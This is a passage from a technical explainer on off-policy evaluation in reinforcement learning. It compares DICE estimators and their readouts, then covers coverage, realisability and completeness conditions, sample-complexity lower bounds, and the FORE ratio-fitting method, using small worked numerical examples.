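The product form can also help when both functions are partly right. If Q is half of Q^π and ζ is halfway between 1 and the true ratio, the primal readout is 0.25 and the dual readout is 0.41. The Lagrangian readout is 0.455, which is closer than either to the true value of 0.5.

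### Why the combined readout lost

Yang and colleagues compared the three readouts on the 10 × 10 grid from the DualDICE tests, on Cartpole and on Reacher. Each log held 400 trajectories, and γ was 0.99. Each task had two main behaviour policies, one closer to the target policy than the other. They left combinations that are biased according to the theorem out of the main comparison.

The dual readout with a penalty on ζ gave the best estimates on all three tasks. The primal readout was much worse. The Lagrangian readout sometimes matched the dual one but generally varied more. Yang and colleagues suggest that double robustness did not help because neither function was exact, so the Lagrangian readout was affected by errors in both.

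The error formula suggests a more specific explanation. The dual readout is the Lagrangian readout with Q = 0, and its error is E[(ζ − ζ*) · r]. Adding a fitted Q replaces the reward r in this formula with Q's Bellman residual. This helps only if the residuals contribute less error than the rewards did. When the objective penalises ζ, training does not push the residuals towards zero. With the penalty ζ²/2, for example, the residuals at the solution equal the ratio ζ*.

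In the three-pair example, the halfway ratio used earlier gave a dual readout of 0.41. Combining that ratio with the Q that exactly solves the penalised problem, whose values are −2.75, −1.075 and −3, gives a Lagrangian readout of 0.0625. The moderate error in the ratio causes a far larger error in this readout because it multiplies residuals of 1.25, 0 and 2.5 instead of rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1. A penalty on Q creates the reverse problem, in which a distorted ratio magnifies any residuals that remain in Q.

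Double robustness therefore gives the most protection when each function is fitted to approximate its own target. Uehara, Huang and Jiang proposed such a combination, with ζ from MWL and Q from MQL. Yang and colleagues tested readouts from the unregularised Lagrangian, but these were less stable and less accurate than the best regularised version.

### Rewards on a different scale

The primal readout was also sensitive to the scaling and shifting of rewards. Yang and colleagues multiplied the grid's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, by 10 or 100, or added 5 or 10 to them, then trained on the changed rewards and converted the estimates back to the original scale. With linear functions, the primal estimates failed to converge in the usual number of steps, while the dual estimates barely changed. Neural networks gave a similar result on all three tasks. Target networks, slowly updated copies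 that stabilise the learning of Q, improved the primal estimates on Reacher but did not remove this sensitivity.

The true ratio does not depend on the rewards, but Q^π does. At γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every reward adds 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 to every value of Q^π, and a network that starts near zero needs many small steps to reach those values. The dual readout is also sensitive to this shift, but less so. Adding 10 to the rewards adds 10 · E[ζ(s, a)] to the estimate, so if the ratios average 1.01 instead of 1, the estimate is off by an extra 0.1 after it is converted back to the original rewards. Normalising the ratios to average 1 prevents this error.

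### BestDICE

The remaining tests changed one switch at a time while keeping the dual readout:

- **Which function to regularise.** A penalty on ζ generally gave better estimates than a penalty on Q. Penalising Q with the reward included produced the bias that the theorem predicts.
- **Reward.** Including it made little difference when the penalty was on ζ, with perhaps a slight advantage.
- **Normalisation.** Removing it made training less stable and increased the error, even with discounting.
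- **Positivity.** Removing it also harmed stability and accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also tried a single-level form, which minimises over Q alone. With the penalty ζ²/2, this form is DualDICE's objective J with Q = −ν and, optionally, the reward added to the residual. They squared residuals computed from a single next state, which introduces the double-sampling bias. The single-level form still reduced the variance on the grid and gave better estimates than the saddle-point version on Cartpole. On Reacher it was biased, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of averaging over next steps with continuous actions. They recommend the saddle-point version unless the actions are discrete and the environment is known to be nearly deterministic.

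BestDICE, the combination recommended overall, regularises ζ but not Q, includes the reward, imposes positivity and normalisation, and uses the dual readout. This amounts to adding the reward and GenDICE's two constraints to DualDICE.

The tests are too limited to justify the name BestDICE. It was the best of the variants that Yang and colleagues tried on three small simulated tasks, with learning rates tuned for each task. The NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the paper did not state the number of runs or compare BestDICE with leading methods from outside the family. Yang and colleagues also warned that having so many choices to search through puts people with little computing power at a disadvantage.

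Other evidence supports the constraints more clearly than the choice of readout. In Cartpole experiments with γ = 0.999 and 25 trials, Uehara, Huang and Jiang also kept MWL's ratio positive and found that normalising it in each batch worked better. However, MQL, which uses the primal readout, appeared to be the most accurate method, ahead of MWL, DualDICE and the state-ratio method with an estimated behaviour policy. MQL used a kernel instead of a trained critic, so the poor primal results of Yang and colleagues may be partly due to the difficulty of training two networks against each other.

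The dual readout can also fail badly. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports 50 trials of GenDICE in each of two simulators of sepsis treatment. The paper gives a target policy's true return as 0.833, but GenDICE's root-mean-square error was about 59 in one simulator and 372 in the other. On some random seeds, training had assigned very large ratios to states with a reward at the end of an episode, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 to obtain a total return multiplied the error by 100. Even before this division, the errors were about 0.6 and 3.7. Unlike BestDICE, GenDICE does not penalise large ratios directly, but the paper's DICE baselines were GenDICE and DualDICE, so it is unknown whether BestDICE would have avoided these failures.

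## Which conditions make the estimate correct?

An exact solution of the saddle-point problem can still give the wrong value if either of two independent conditions fails. The coverage condition requires the log to contain enough of what the target policy would do. The second condition requires the function classes for ζ and its critic to be able to express the right answer and rule out wrong ones.

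### A pair missing from the log

Suppose that in the three-pair example the log contains no transitions from (B, stay), and each of the two pairs at A makes up half of it. The DualDICE objective is then

J = ½ · [0.5(g − 0.5b)² + 0.5(w − 0.5g)²] − 0.5g.

If b = 2g and w = 0.5g, both squares are zero and J = −0.5g, which falls without bound as g grows. With the original shares, the square for (B, stay) prevented this by penalising large values of b.

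No ζ satisfies the flow constraints either, because the target policy spends half of its discounted time at (B, stay) and no weighting of the logged pairs can put any occupancy there. A neural network trained for a fixed number of steps will still return a finite estimate, which may look reasonable.

No other estimator could recover the value from this log without further assumptions, because the log contains no information about the rewards in B. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. This is called partial identification, where the data only narrow the answer to a range. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes the tightest such range with two linear programs, assuming that average outcomes change only gradually between similar cases.

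### Effective sample size

The log may also contain a pair only rarely. If (B, stay) makes up 0.01 of the log and each of the other pairs makes up 0.495, the objective has a minimum again, but the ratio at (B, stay) is 0.5/0.01 = 50. In a log of 1,000 transitions, the ten or so from (B, stay) would have half of the total weight in the estimate.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of samples:

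n_eff = n / E[ζ*(s, a)²].

With the original shares, the mean squared ratio is 0.4 · 1.25² + 0.2 · 2.5² = 1.875, so 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 533. With the new shares, the mean squared ratio is about 25.5 and the effective sample size is about 39.

This conversion is exact when transitions are deterministic, as they are here, and every reward carries independent noise with variance σ². The large-sample variance that Uehara and colleagues derived for the tabular case then reduces to σ² · E[ζ*²]/n. If the log came from the target policy's occupancy, every ratio would be 1 and the variance would be σ²/n, so n_eff is the number of such samples that would give the same accuracy. For σ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.02 with the original shares and 0.08 with the new ones. When the noise differs between pairs, the general formula weights each squared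 ratio by the noise at that pair, so a large ratio adds less variance where outcomes are more predictable.

### Bounded ratios and weak overlap

Many theorems, including the one for DualDICE, assume that ζ* never exceeds some constant C. This condition is much milder than the one importance sampling needs, because ζ* is a ratio for single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories.

The largest ratio can still exaggerate the difficulty. If the target policy spends a thousandth of its time at a pair that makes up a hundred-thousandth of the log, the ratio there is 100, but the pair adds only 0.00001 · 100² = 0.1 to the mean squared ratio. The mean squared ratio never exceeds the maximum ratio, and Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that it can replace C in some error bounds.

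In continuous problems, the ratio can be unbounded and still have a finite mean square. Suppose the logged data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target policy's occupancy has density (2/3) · x^(−1/3). The ratio grows without limit near zero, but its mean square is 4/3. If the occupancy instead has density (1/2) · x^(−1/2), the mean square is infinite, although the ratio still averages 1 and the value is still well defined.

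Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, truncate the large ratios in a doubly robust estimator. If the ratio has a finite mean square, the error shrinks like 1/√T as the number of time steps T grows, the same rate as with bounded ratios. If the mean square is infinite, the estimate still converges to the true value, but more slowly. No method can guarantee a faster rate over a class of problems restricted only by how quickly the influence of past states fades.

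Truncation reduces variance but adds some bias. When (B, stay) has a share of 0.01, capping the ratio at 10 reduces the mean squared weight from 25.5 to about 1.5. However, the dual readout falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because the cap removes most of the weight on the only reward. The doubly robust version replaces the missing weight with the Q-function's prediction. If Q gives (B, stay) a value of 1.8 instead of 2 and is otherwise consistent with the Bellman equation, the bias is only −0.04. Truncation therefore works best when Q is fairly accurate for the rarely logged pairs, where it is also hardest to learn.

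### Coverage through features

Ratios between individual pairs ignore what a function class can infer about one pair from data on another. For linear functions, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a measure of coverage that takes this into account. They analysed LSTDQ, the least-squares method to which MWL and MQL reduce with shared linear features ψ(s, a). They assume that Q^π is exactly a weighted sum of the features and that the matrix M = E[ψ(s, a)(ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′))ᵀ] is invertible. Their measure, the feature-dynamics coverage, is

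C_ψ = (1 − γ)² · ψ₀ᵀ · M⁻¹ · Σ · (M⁻¹)ᵀ · ψ₀,

where ψ₀ is the average feature vector of the target policy's first state and action, and Σ is the average of ψ(s, a)ψ(s, a)ᵀ over the log. In words, LSTDQ implicitly fits a linear model that predicts the next features from the current ones. Starting from ψ₀ and applying this model repeatedly gives a discounted average of predicted features, provided that the predictions do not grow faster than discounting shrinks them. C_ψ is large when this average points in a direction that is rare in the log.

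With a separate feature for each pair, C_ψ equals the mean squared occupancy ratio. With other features, it equals the mean square of the weights that MWL finds. The main term in the error of the estimated value is of order

V_max · √(C_ψ · log(1/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible discounted sum of rewards and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

C_ψ can be finite even when the log misses a pair that the target policy visits. Take the log without (B, stay) and a single feature equal to 1 at (A, go), 0.8 at (A, wait) and 2 at (B, stay). These are the true Q-values, so the correct weight on the feature is 1. From the two logged pairs,

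M = 0.5 · 1 · (1 − 0.5 · 2) + 0.5 · 0.8 · (0.8 − 0.5 · 1) = 0.12.

The average of ψ · r is 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.12 as well. LSTDQ therefore gives a weight of 0.12/0.12 = 1 and the correct value of 0.5. C_ψ is about 14.2, compared with about 1.5 for the original log. The corresponding MWL weights are 4.17 for "go" and 3.33 for "wait". They also give 0.5 · 3.33 · 0.3 = 0.5, although they are not occupancy ratios, since the target policy never waits.

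The feature, not the log, implies that staying in B is worth 2.5 times as much as waiting in A. If the reward in B were 0, the log would be identical and the estimate would still be 0.5, but the true value would be 0.

Earlier analyses of LSTDQ often used the smallest singular value of M to measure coverage. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies this value by 100 without changing the estimate, whereas C_ψ does not depend on the features' units. Amortila and colleagues also proved a bound that uses a version of C_ψ that an evaluator can compute from the log, unlike the true occupancy ratio. This bound has an extra factor that grows with the number of features. A small value of this version shows that the log constrains the linear fit well, but not that Q^π is linear in the features.

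### Realisability

A function class is realisable if it contains the true function. The minimax methods of Uehara and colleagues need two realisable classes. In MWL, the critic class should include Q^π, so that the largest violation over that class bounds the error in the value. If the class of candidate ratios also includes ζ*, that candidate has no violation. The estimated value is then correct with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

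Both requirements can be relaxed a little. Q^π can be a weighted average of functions in the critic class rather than a member of it. If no candidate satisfies all the constraints, the smallest achievable violation appears in the error bound as an approximation error. Q^π and ζ* swap roles in the guarantee for MQL, so its candidates should include Q^π, and its critics should include ζ* or functions whose weighted average is ζ*.

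A finite log adds two terms to the bound. One depends on how well the functions in the two classes can fit random noise. The other is a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n, faster than the N^(−1/4) rate in DualDICE's original theorem, because the minimax argument bounds the error in the value directly, without first requiring an accurate ratio.

For finite classes, Jiang and Xie state the MQL bound in a form that is easy to evaluate. When Q^π and ζ* are both realisable, the error in the normalised value is at most of order

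V_max · W · √(log(K_Q · K_ζ/δ)/n),

where W is the largest weight that any function in the ratio class assigns, and K_Q and K_ζ are the numbers of functions in the two classes. Suppose that each class has 1,000 functions, δ is 0.05 and the log has 10,000 transitions. In the three-pair example V_max is 2. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound is about 0.2 when W = 2.5 and about 4 when W = 50. The second figure is useless, since the value must lie between 0 and 1. If all the weighting functions average one over the log, W can be replaced by its square root, which reduces the second figure to about 0.6.

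These bounds cover the worst environment and the worst functions in each class, so actual errors can be much smaller. The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities affect the error than for predicting its size. The range of the weights matters far more than the size of each class, which enters only through its logarithm, and the number of states does not appear at all.

### What a poor critic misses

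Without a suitable critic, a candidate can pass every test and still give the wrong value. Suppose that the MWL critics are all constant functions. For a constant c, the violation is

(1 − γ) · c · (1 − E[ζ(s, a)]),

which is zero for any weights that average one. In the three-pair example with its original shares, a weight of 5 at (B, stay) and 0 elsewhere passes and gives a value of 1. A weight of 2.5 at (A, go) and 0 elsewhere also passes, and gives a value of 0. More data would not distinguish between them.

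Using a critic that depends on the state but not the action is a more tempting mistake, because such a critic can detect many errors. It checks that the flow into each state matches the weighted time spent there, a condition that every policy's occupancy satisfies. Weights of 0 for "go", 2.5 for "wait" and 0 for "stay" therefore pass, although they describe a policy that always waits and give its value, 0.3, instead of the target policy's 0.5. Adding the action to the critic's inputs exposes the error, because the flow constraint at (A, wait) requires a weight of zero.

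A rich critic class detects more violations, but it also finds more accidental ones in a finite log.

### Completeness

Some methods require a stronger property than realisability. The Bellman operator turns a candidate Q into the right side of the Bellman equation:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(PQ)(s, a).

A class is complete if TQ belongs to it whenever Q does. For a finite class, completeness implies realisability, because applying T repeatedly to any member converges to Q^π.

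Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) shows why this property is useful. FQE starts from an arbitrary Q, computes the targets r + γQ(s′, a′) from the log, fits a new Q to them by regression, and repeats. Each regression estimates TQ, so the class has to contain TQ for every Q that may arise. If the class contains Q^π but is not complete, FQE can diverge even with unlimited data, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996.

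A small example is enough. State A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. Each state has one action, all rewards are zero, γ = 0.9, and each state makes up half of the log. The class contains every multiple of the function that is 1 at A and 2 at B. The true Q-function is zero everywhere, so it belongs to the class. Suppose that the current estimate is θ at A and 2θ at B. The regression target is then 0.9 · 2θ = 1.8θ at both states, and the closest multiple has the coefficient

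(1 · 1.8θ + 2 · 1.8θ)/(1² + 2²) = 1.08θ.

Each round increases the error by 8%, so after 100 rounds it has grown about 2,200-fold. With a start in A, the occupancy ratio never exceeds 1.8, so poor coverage does not cause this growth. LSTDQ solves for the fixed point directly and gets the correct answer, zero.

The example also shows that enlarging a class can destroy completeness, although it cannot destroy realisability. The class that contains only the zero function is complete here, but adding the other multiples makes it incomplete, because T maps them to functions with equal values at A and B. Jiang and Xie point out that this makes it hard to choose a model, because a richer class may violate the assumption more than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary regression it can only improve the best available fit.

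When completeness holds, coverage and a small function class are enough. Jiang and Xie show this for a method that minimises squared Bellman residuals and uses a second function to correct for double sampling. The error in the value equals the average residual over the target policy's occupancy, d^π. Residuals can be estimated only under d^D from the logged data, but if the ratio is at most C, the mean squared residual under d^π is at most C times the one under d^D. The final error is therefore at most of order V_max · √(C · log(K/δ)/n), where K is the number of functions in the class.

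DualDICE has its own completeness condition, which is that the class for ζ contains ν − γPν for every candidate ν. Otherwise, its inner maximisation does not represent the squared residual exactly. Jiang and Xie therefore place DualDICE among the methods that learn the ratio under a completeness condition. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, it is enough for the classes to contain the true solution (ν*, ζ*). At that solution, no other ν lowers the objective and no other ζ raises it, and the solution for ζ is unique because the objective is strictly concave in ζ. Completeness becomes important when the log is finite, because the error analysis then has to compare all the candidates that nearly solve the problem. FORE, a recent ratio estimator, does not require completeness.

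### How many samples can be necessary

Coverage and a realisable class for Q^π are not always enough to make the estimate correct, although similar conditions are enough in ordinary regression. Several lower bounds prove this, and they apply to every possible algorithm.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes a strong form of realisability, in which the Q-function of every policy is linear in d features. It also assumes the best possible feature coverage: the log spreads evenly over all d directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ψψᵀ is 1/d, its maximum. Under these assumptions, any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9, where H is the number of steps. With 20 features and 10 steps, (d/2)^H is ten billion.

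Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to errors that grow across steps. A small error in the fitted values at the last step enters the regression targets for the step before, and each earlier step can multiply it by a constant factor. With only one step, no fitted values enter the targets, and a number of samples polynomial in d is enough for accurate estimates under the same assumptions.

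The hard problems have only two actions and a number of states proportional to d · H, a few hundred in this example. If the log covered every state-action pair well, a tabular method would solve them with a moderate number of samples. The log must therefore miss, or almost miss, some pairs that matter, even though it covers every direction in feature space. In the discounted setting, Amortila, Jiang and Xie showed in 2020 that feature coverage can leave the answer undetermined even with unlimited data in a problem with two states, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues recount in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

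The three-pair example without "wait" shows how this can happen. Let R be the unknown reward in B, and suppose the log contains only transitions from A to B. The true Q-values are R at A and 2R at B, so a single feature with values 1 at A and 2 at B can represent them exactly for any R. The feature is 1 in every logged transition, so the log covers the whole one-dimensional feature space. But the Bellman equation for those transitions is Q(A) = 0.5 · Q(B), which every multiple of the feature satisfies, so transitions from A cannot determine R, however many are logged.

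These results left open whether bounded occupancy ratios, a stronger form of coverage, would be enough, and Foster and colleagues proved that they are not. In their first theorem, the data share of every pair is at least a sixteenth of the probability with which any policy can visit it at any step. The class for Q has only two functions, which include the Q-function of every policy. Even so, for every S of at least 9, there is a family of problems with up to S states in which any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to learn a policy close to the best one. With 10¹⁵ states, that is 100,000 samples up to a constant factor, and with infinitely many states no finite number is enough. The theorem is about learning a policy, but the construction extends to evaluation, and Jiang and Xie cite it as settling the question for both.

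The cause is what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The log has enough data on the relevant states, but it also contains states that no policy can reach. Each state is reachable in some problem in the family, so the algorithm can't determine in advance which ones to ignore. The unreachable states produce misleading correlations with the reachable ones, which leave the dynamics uncertain.

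Such a log might seem artificial, since real data come from policies that actually ran. A second theorem covers this case, but its lower bound is the smallest of three quantities, up to a constant factor:

- S^(1/3)/(log S)²;
- 2^(C/32), where C ≥ 64 limits the ratios;
- 2^(1/(1−γ)).

When C = 64, the second quantity is only 4, so the theorem does not rule out accurate learning from few samples. When C = 640, that quantity is about a million. The theorem shows that no general guarantee can depend only polynomially on C, the horizon and the size of the function class, but it is much less informative about logs whose ratios are known to be small.

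### Why the positive theorems still hold

The positive and negative results hold under different assumptions. In this table, S is the number of states. The sample sizes are for a fixed accuracy and omit constants and, in the first two rows, factors that depend on γ.

| Function classes | Log | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| a complete class for Q | ratio at most C | C · log(class size) are enough |
| one class contains Q^π, another contains ζ* | ratio and candidate weights at most C | C² · log(product of class sizes) are enough |
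| Q-functions of all policies are linear in d features | covers all feature directions evenly | at least (d/2)^H |
| Q-functions of all policies are in a class of two | ratio at most 16 | at least S^(1/3) |

The first row also assumes completeness. A linear Markov decision process satisfies this condition because its rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so applying the Bellman operator to any function gives a linear function. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, list coverage of all feature directions as the standard condition for evaluation in this setting. Wang and colleagues assume the same kind of coverage, but it is not enough without linear transitions.

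The second row adds knowledge about the ratio. In the problems of Foster and colleagues, the class for Q is tiny, but the ratio differs from one problem to another because it depends on which states are reachable. The minimax bound grows with the logarithm of the size of the ratio class. For this bound and the result of Foster and colleagues both to hold, the logarithm of the size of any class that contains the right ratio for every problem in the family must grow at least like S^(1/3).

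A stronger form of coverage can also make up for the missing assumption. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm, BVFT, that chooses between two candidate Q-functions when one of them is correct. It puts pairs in the same group if each candidate assigns them about the same value. The number of groups depends on the desired precision but not on the number of states. Treating each group as a single pair gives a coarser environment that still has the correct Q-function. However, the log must cover the target policy's occupancy in this coarser environment, which may differ greatly from its occupancy in the real one. Jiang and Xie note that coverage conditions of this kind are hard to interpret, which is a common problem for methods that assume only that Q^π is realisable. For linear functions, C_ψ is easier to interpret.

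For DICE methods, the assumption about the ratio is the difficult one in practice. Q^π depends only on the environment and the target policy, so an expert may have some idea of its shape. The ratio also depends on how the data were collected, and it may not exist if coverage is poor. In a log of unknown origin, even a simple policy in a simple environment can have an irregular ratio, for example if one release of a website's software showed certain pages far more often than the next. A flexible network can represent such a ratio, but the bounds then require more data and the optimisation is harder.

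All these theorems also require the recorded state to contain everything relevant to the next step, which rules out hidden confounding. If the current record lacks some of this information but the whole history contains it, an evaluator can treat the history as the state. Uehara and colleagues show that the occupancy ratio between histories is then essentially the product of action probabilities used in importance sampling. Coverage must therefore hold for whole histories, and the estimate is again subject to the curse of horizon.

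## Can the ratio be learned without an adversarial critic?

DICE methods learn the ratio by training it against a critic. This adversarial training can be unstable, and its error bounds depend on what both the ratio and critic function classes can represent. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, replace it with a series of ordinary minimisations. Their method, FORE, starts with a guess at the ratio and improves it round by round, much as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) improves a Q-function.

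### The adjoint Bellman operator

Suppose ζ is the current guess, so that the reweighted log has the distribution ζ · d^D. Each round of FORE approximates an update that moves this distribution one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution and divides by the data distribution:

(Bζ)(s′, a′) = π(a′|s′) · [(1 − γ)μ₀(s′) + γ · Σ ζ(s, a)d^D(s, a)T(s′|s, a)] / d^D(s′, a′), where the sum is over all pairs (s, a).

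B is the adjoint Bellman operator. The Bellman operator carries values back from later pairs to earlier ones, while B carries weight forward. The equation Bζ = ζ is the conservation rule divided by d^D, so the true ratio ζ* is the only one the update leaves unchanged.

In the three-pair example, start with a ratio of 1 everywhere. The pair (A, go) receives 0.5 from the starting distribution and 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 from (A, wait), so its new ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Nothing leads to (A, wait) under the target policy, so its ratio drops to 0. The pair (B, stay) receives 0.5 · (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3, which gives a ratio of 1.5. One more round produces the true ratios:

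| Round | (A, go) | (A, wait) | (B, stay) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Two rounds are enough here because every pair leads to (B, stay) within two steps. Most problems need many more.

The value estimate need not improve in every round, since it gets slightly worse in the first. The guarantee applies to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the reweighted log and the true occupancy, Σ d · log(d/d^π) with d = ζ · d^D. Each exact update reduces this divergence to at most γ times its previous size. This is because the updated distribution and d^π share the same starting part, with weight 1 − γ, and can differ only in the remaining part, with weight γ. Sending two distributions through the same random transitions also cannot increase the divergence between them. The argument works for any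 f-divergence, but the KL divergence leads to a particularly simple loss.

### A loss with nothing to maximise

The evaluator cannot compute Bζ directly, but the average of Bζ multiplied by any function h requires only logged transitions and starting states:

E[(Bζ)(s, a) · h(s, a)] = (1 − γ) · E[h(s₀, a₀)] + γ · E[ζ(s, a) · h(s′, a′)].

FORE writes the next ratio as exp(h(s, a)) divided by its average over the log, which makes every ratio positive and their average 1. The KL divergence from Bζ to this new ratio then consists of a term that does not involve h and

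log E[exp(h(s, a))] − (1 − γ) · E[h(s₀, a₀)] − γ · E[ζ(s, a) · h(s′, a′)].

FORE minimises this expression over h while holding the old ratio ζ fixed, then replaces ζ with the new ratio and repeats. The loss is convex in h. It depends on the next state only through a plain average, so one logged next state per transition is enough, avoiding the double-sampling problem. Gradient-boosted trees or neural networks can fit h. FORE uses the same inputs as DualDICE, so it does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

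Write g, w and b for the values of h at (A, go), (A, wait) and (B, stay). The loss in the first round is then

log(0.4e^g + 0.4e^w + 0.2e^b) − 0.7g − 0.3b.

Minimising it gives ratios that approach 1.75, 0 and 1.5, but w must fall towards minus infinity because an exponential is never zero. FORE's full-coverage theory excludes this case by requiring a positive true ratio wherever the log has data. In the example, the initial divergence is infinite because 40% of the log's weight is on a pair that the target policy never visits. The bound is γ times that divergence, so it is also infinite and gives no guarantee.

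Such zeros are common when the target policy is deterministic and there are few actions. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest restricting the data distribution to the pairs that the target policy visits, if these are known. An evaluator can at least remove logged actions that the target policy gives zero probability.

### Why a realisable ratio is enough

With a restricted function class, each round returns the member of the class closest to Bζ. In FQE, the corresponding step can undo the progress made by the Bellman update, which is why its guarantees usually require completeness. FORE avoids this because it measures closeness with the same divergence that the update shrinks. If the class of functions h is convex and includes the logarithm of ζ*, choosing the closest member cannot increase the divergence from ζ*. Each round therefore still shrinks the divergence by the factor γ after fitting,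 even if the class contains none of the intermediate updates.

If the class does not contain the true ratio, the remaining divergence is at most proportional to the smallest divergence the class can achieve, divided by 1 − γ. With a finite log and d linear features, the error in the value is of order √(d/n)/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes about four times as much data, compared with sixteen times in DualDICE's original theorem. The constant may be large, since it grows with an unspecified power of the largest ratio the class allows. Convergence can also be slow. For γ = 0.99 and n = 10,000, it takes about 1,840 rounds to make the iteration error in the theorem negligible.

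The theorem assumes independent transitions and exact minimisation in every round. Its convexity condition covers linear functions but not ordinary neural networks. FORE doesn't need a suitable critic, but it still needs a suitable model of the ratio, and it is hard to know anything about the ratio when the log's origin is unknown.

### Ratios as weights for FQE

An estimated ratio can also stabilise FQE. FQE's regressions give the most weight to state-action pairs that are common in the log, but the Bellman update is guaranteed to shrink errors only when they are averaged over the target policy's occupancy or a similar distribution. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) therefore multiplies each transition's squared error by its occupancy ratio and leaves the rest of FQE unchanged.

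The two-state example in which FQE diverged shows the effect. The fitted values there are θ at A and 2θ at B, the Bellman target is 1.8θ at both, and equal weights multiplied θ by 1.08 in each round. If the target policy starts in A, it spends 0.1 of its discounted time there and 0.9 in B. With these weights, the new coefficient is

(0.1 · 1 · 1.8θ + 0.9 · 2 · 1.8θ)/(0.1 · 1² + 0.9 · 2²) ≈ 0.92θ.

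After 100 rounds, the error has fallen to about 0.04% of its original size.

In general, the weighted update multiplies errors by at most √γ. The conservation rule implies that d^π is at least γ times the distribution one step later, so moving one step forward multiplies an average squared error by at most 1/γ. The Bellman update also multiplies the squared error by γ². Together, these steps multiply the average squared error by at most γ, and its square root by at most √γ. This argument requires a convex class for Q but not completeness.

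Errors in the estimated weights matter only to the extent that the function class cannot represent the Bellman updates. Van der Laan and Kallus proved that, with FORE weights, the estimated Q-function converges to the true one if the classes contain Q^π and the ratio, coverage holds, and further regularity conditions are met. The estimated ratio and Q-function can then go into the doubly robust readout. The conditions for these theoretical guarantees again exclude ordinary neural networks.

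### Tests of FORE and weighted FQE

The first test in the FORE paper adapts a seven-state counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995. The true ratio is 0.22 at six of the states and 15.8 at the seventh, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The test uses exact averages, so there is no sampling noise. Linear FQE multiplies its error by 2.1 in each round, even though its function class contains the true value function. Weighting FQE by FORE's ratio reduces this factor to 0.80, and FORE's own recursion converges to the true ratio.

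The second test has one continuous state variable, one continuous action and Gaussian noise. Van der Laan and Kallus generated 300 logs of each size from 500 to 10,000 transitions. Root-mean-square errors in the value with 10,000 transitions were:

| Method | What it learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MQL | Q-function, with a critic | 0.025 |
| FQE with FORE weights | ratio, then Q-function | 0.052 |
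| MWL | ratio, with a critic | 0.319 |
| FORE | ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | ratio, with a critic | 0.543 |
| Unweighted linear FQE | Q-function | about 41,800 |

FORE recovered the ratio more accurately than MWL and DualDICE at every sample size, but MWL estimated the value more accurately than FORE. This can happen because the average ratio error weights all pairs equally, while the value estimate is most sensitive to errors where rewards are large. MQL, which uses a critic, gave the most accurate value estimates. In a further test with 5,000 transitions and 500 repetitions, the errors of the three ratio methods grew roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while MQL and weighted FQE were less sensitive to the discount.

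The design favours methods that depend on realisability, because the features for the ratio included the true log-ratio, as one of three, and those for the value class included the true Q-function. The results therefore confirm the mechanism but do not show how FORE performs when the form of the ratio is unknown.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested FQE with learned FORE weights on a noisy version of Cartpole that restarts after each failure. On 50 logs of 25,000 transitions with γ = 0.98, weighting reduced the mean absolute error from 6.000 to 5.148. It helped on 44 of the 50 logs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average reduction was 0.611 to 1.087. The improvement was consistent but small. The median effective sample size was 76% of the log, so the mismatch to correct was not severe. On Baird's example and randomly generated sparse problems, both small and finite, exact weights prevented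 the slow convergence or divergence of ordinary FQE.

### Stopping at the edge of the log

FORE has no correct ratio to find when the log lacks something that the target policy does. Coverage-stopped FORE changes the question. It imagines following the target policy until it is about to enter a pair that the log does not cover, and stopping there before collecting the reward. If T is the time of this first uncovered pair, the stopped value is

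V_stop = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1)r_(T−1)].

V_stop is a lower bound on ρ(π) when rewards are non-negative, because stopping only removes non-negative terms. If some rewards are negative, V_stop can exceed ρ(π), because the removed terms may sum to less than zero.

The stopped ratios average to m = 1 − E[γᵀ] instead of 1, and 1 − m is the share of discounted time that lies beyond the log. If every reward is between r_min and r_max, then

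V_stop + (1 − m) · r_min ≤ ρ(π) ≤ V_stop + (1 − m) · r_max.

On the three-pair log without (B, stay), the target policy collects a reward of 0 for "go" and then reaches an uncovered pair, so T = 1, V_stop = 0 and m = 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value is between 0 and 0.5, the same range as before. Ordinary FORE would rescale its weights to average 1, which would hide the missing half.

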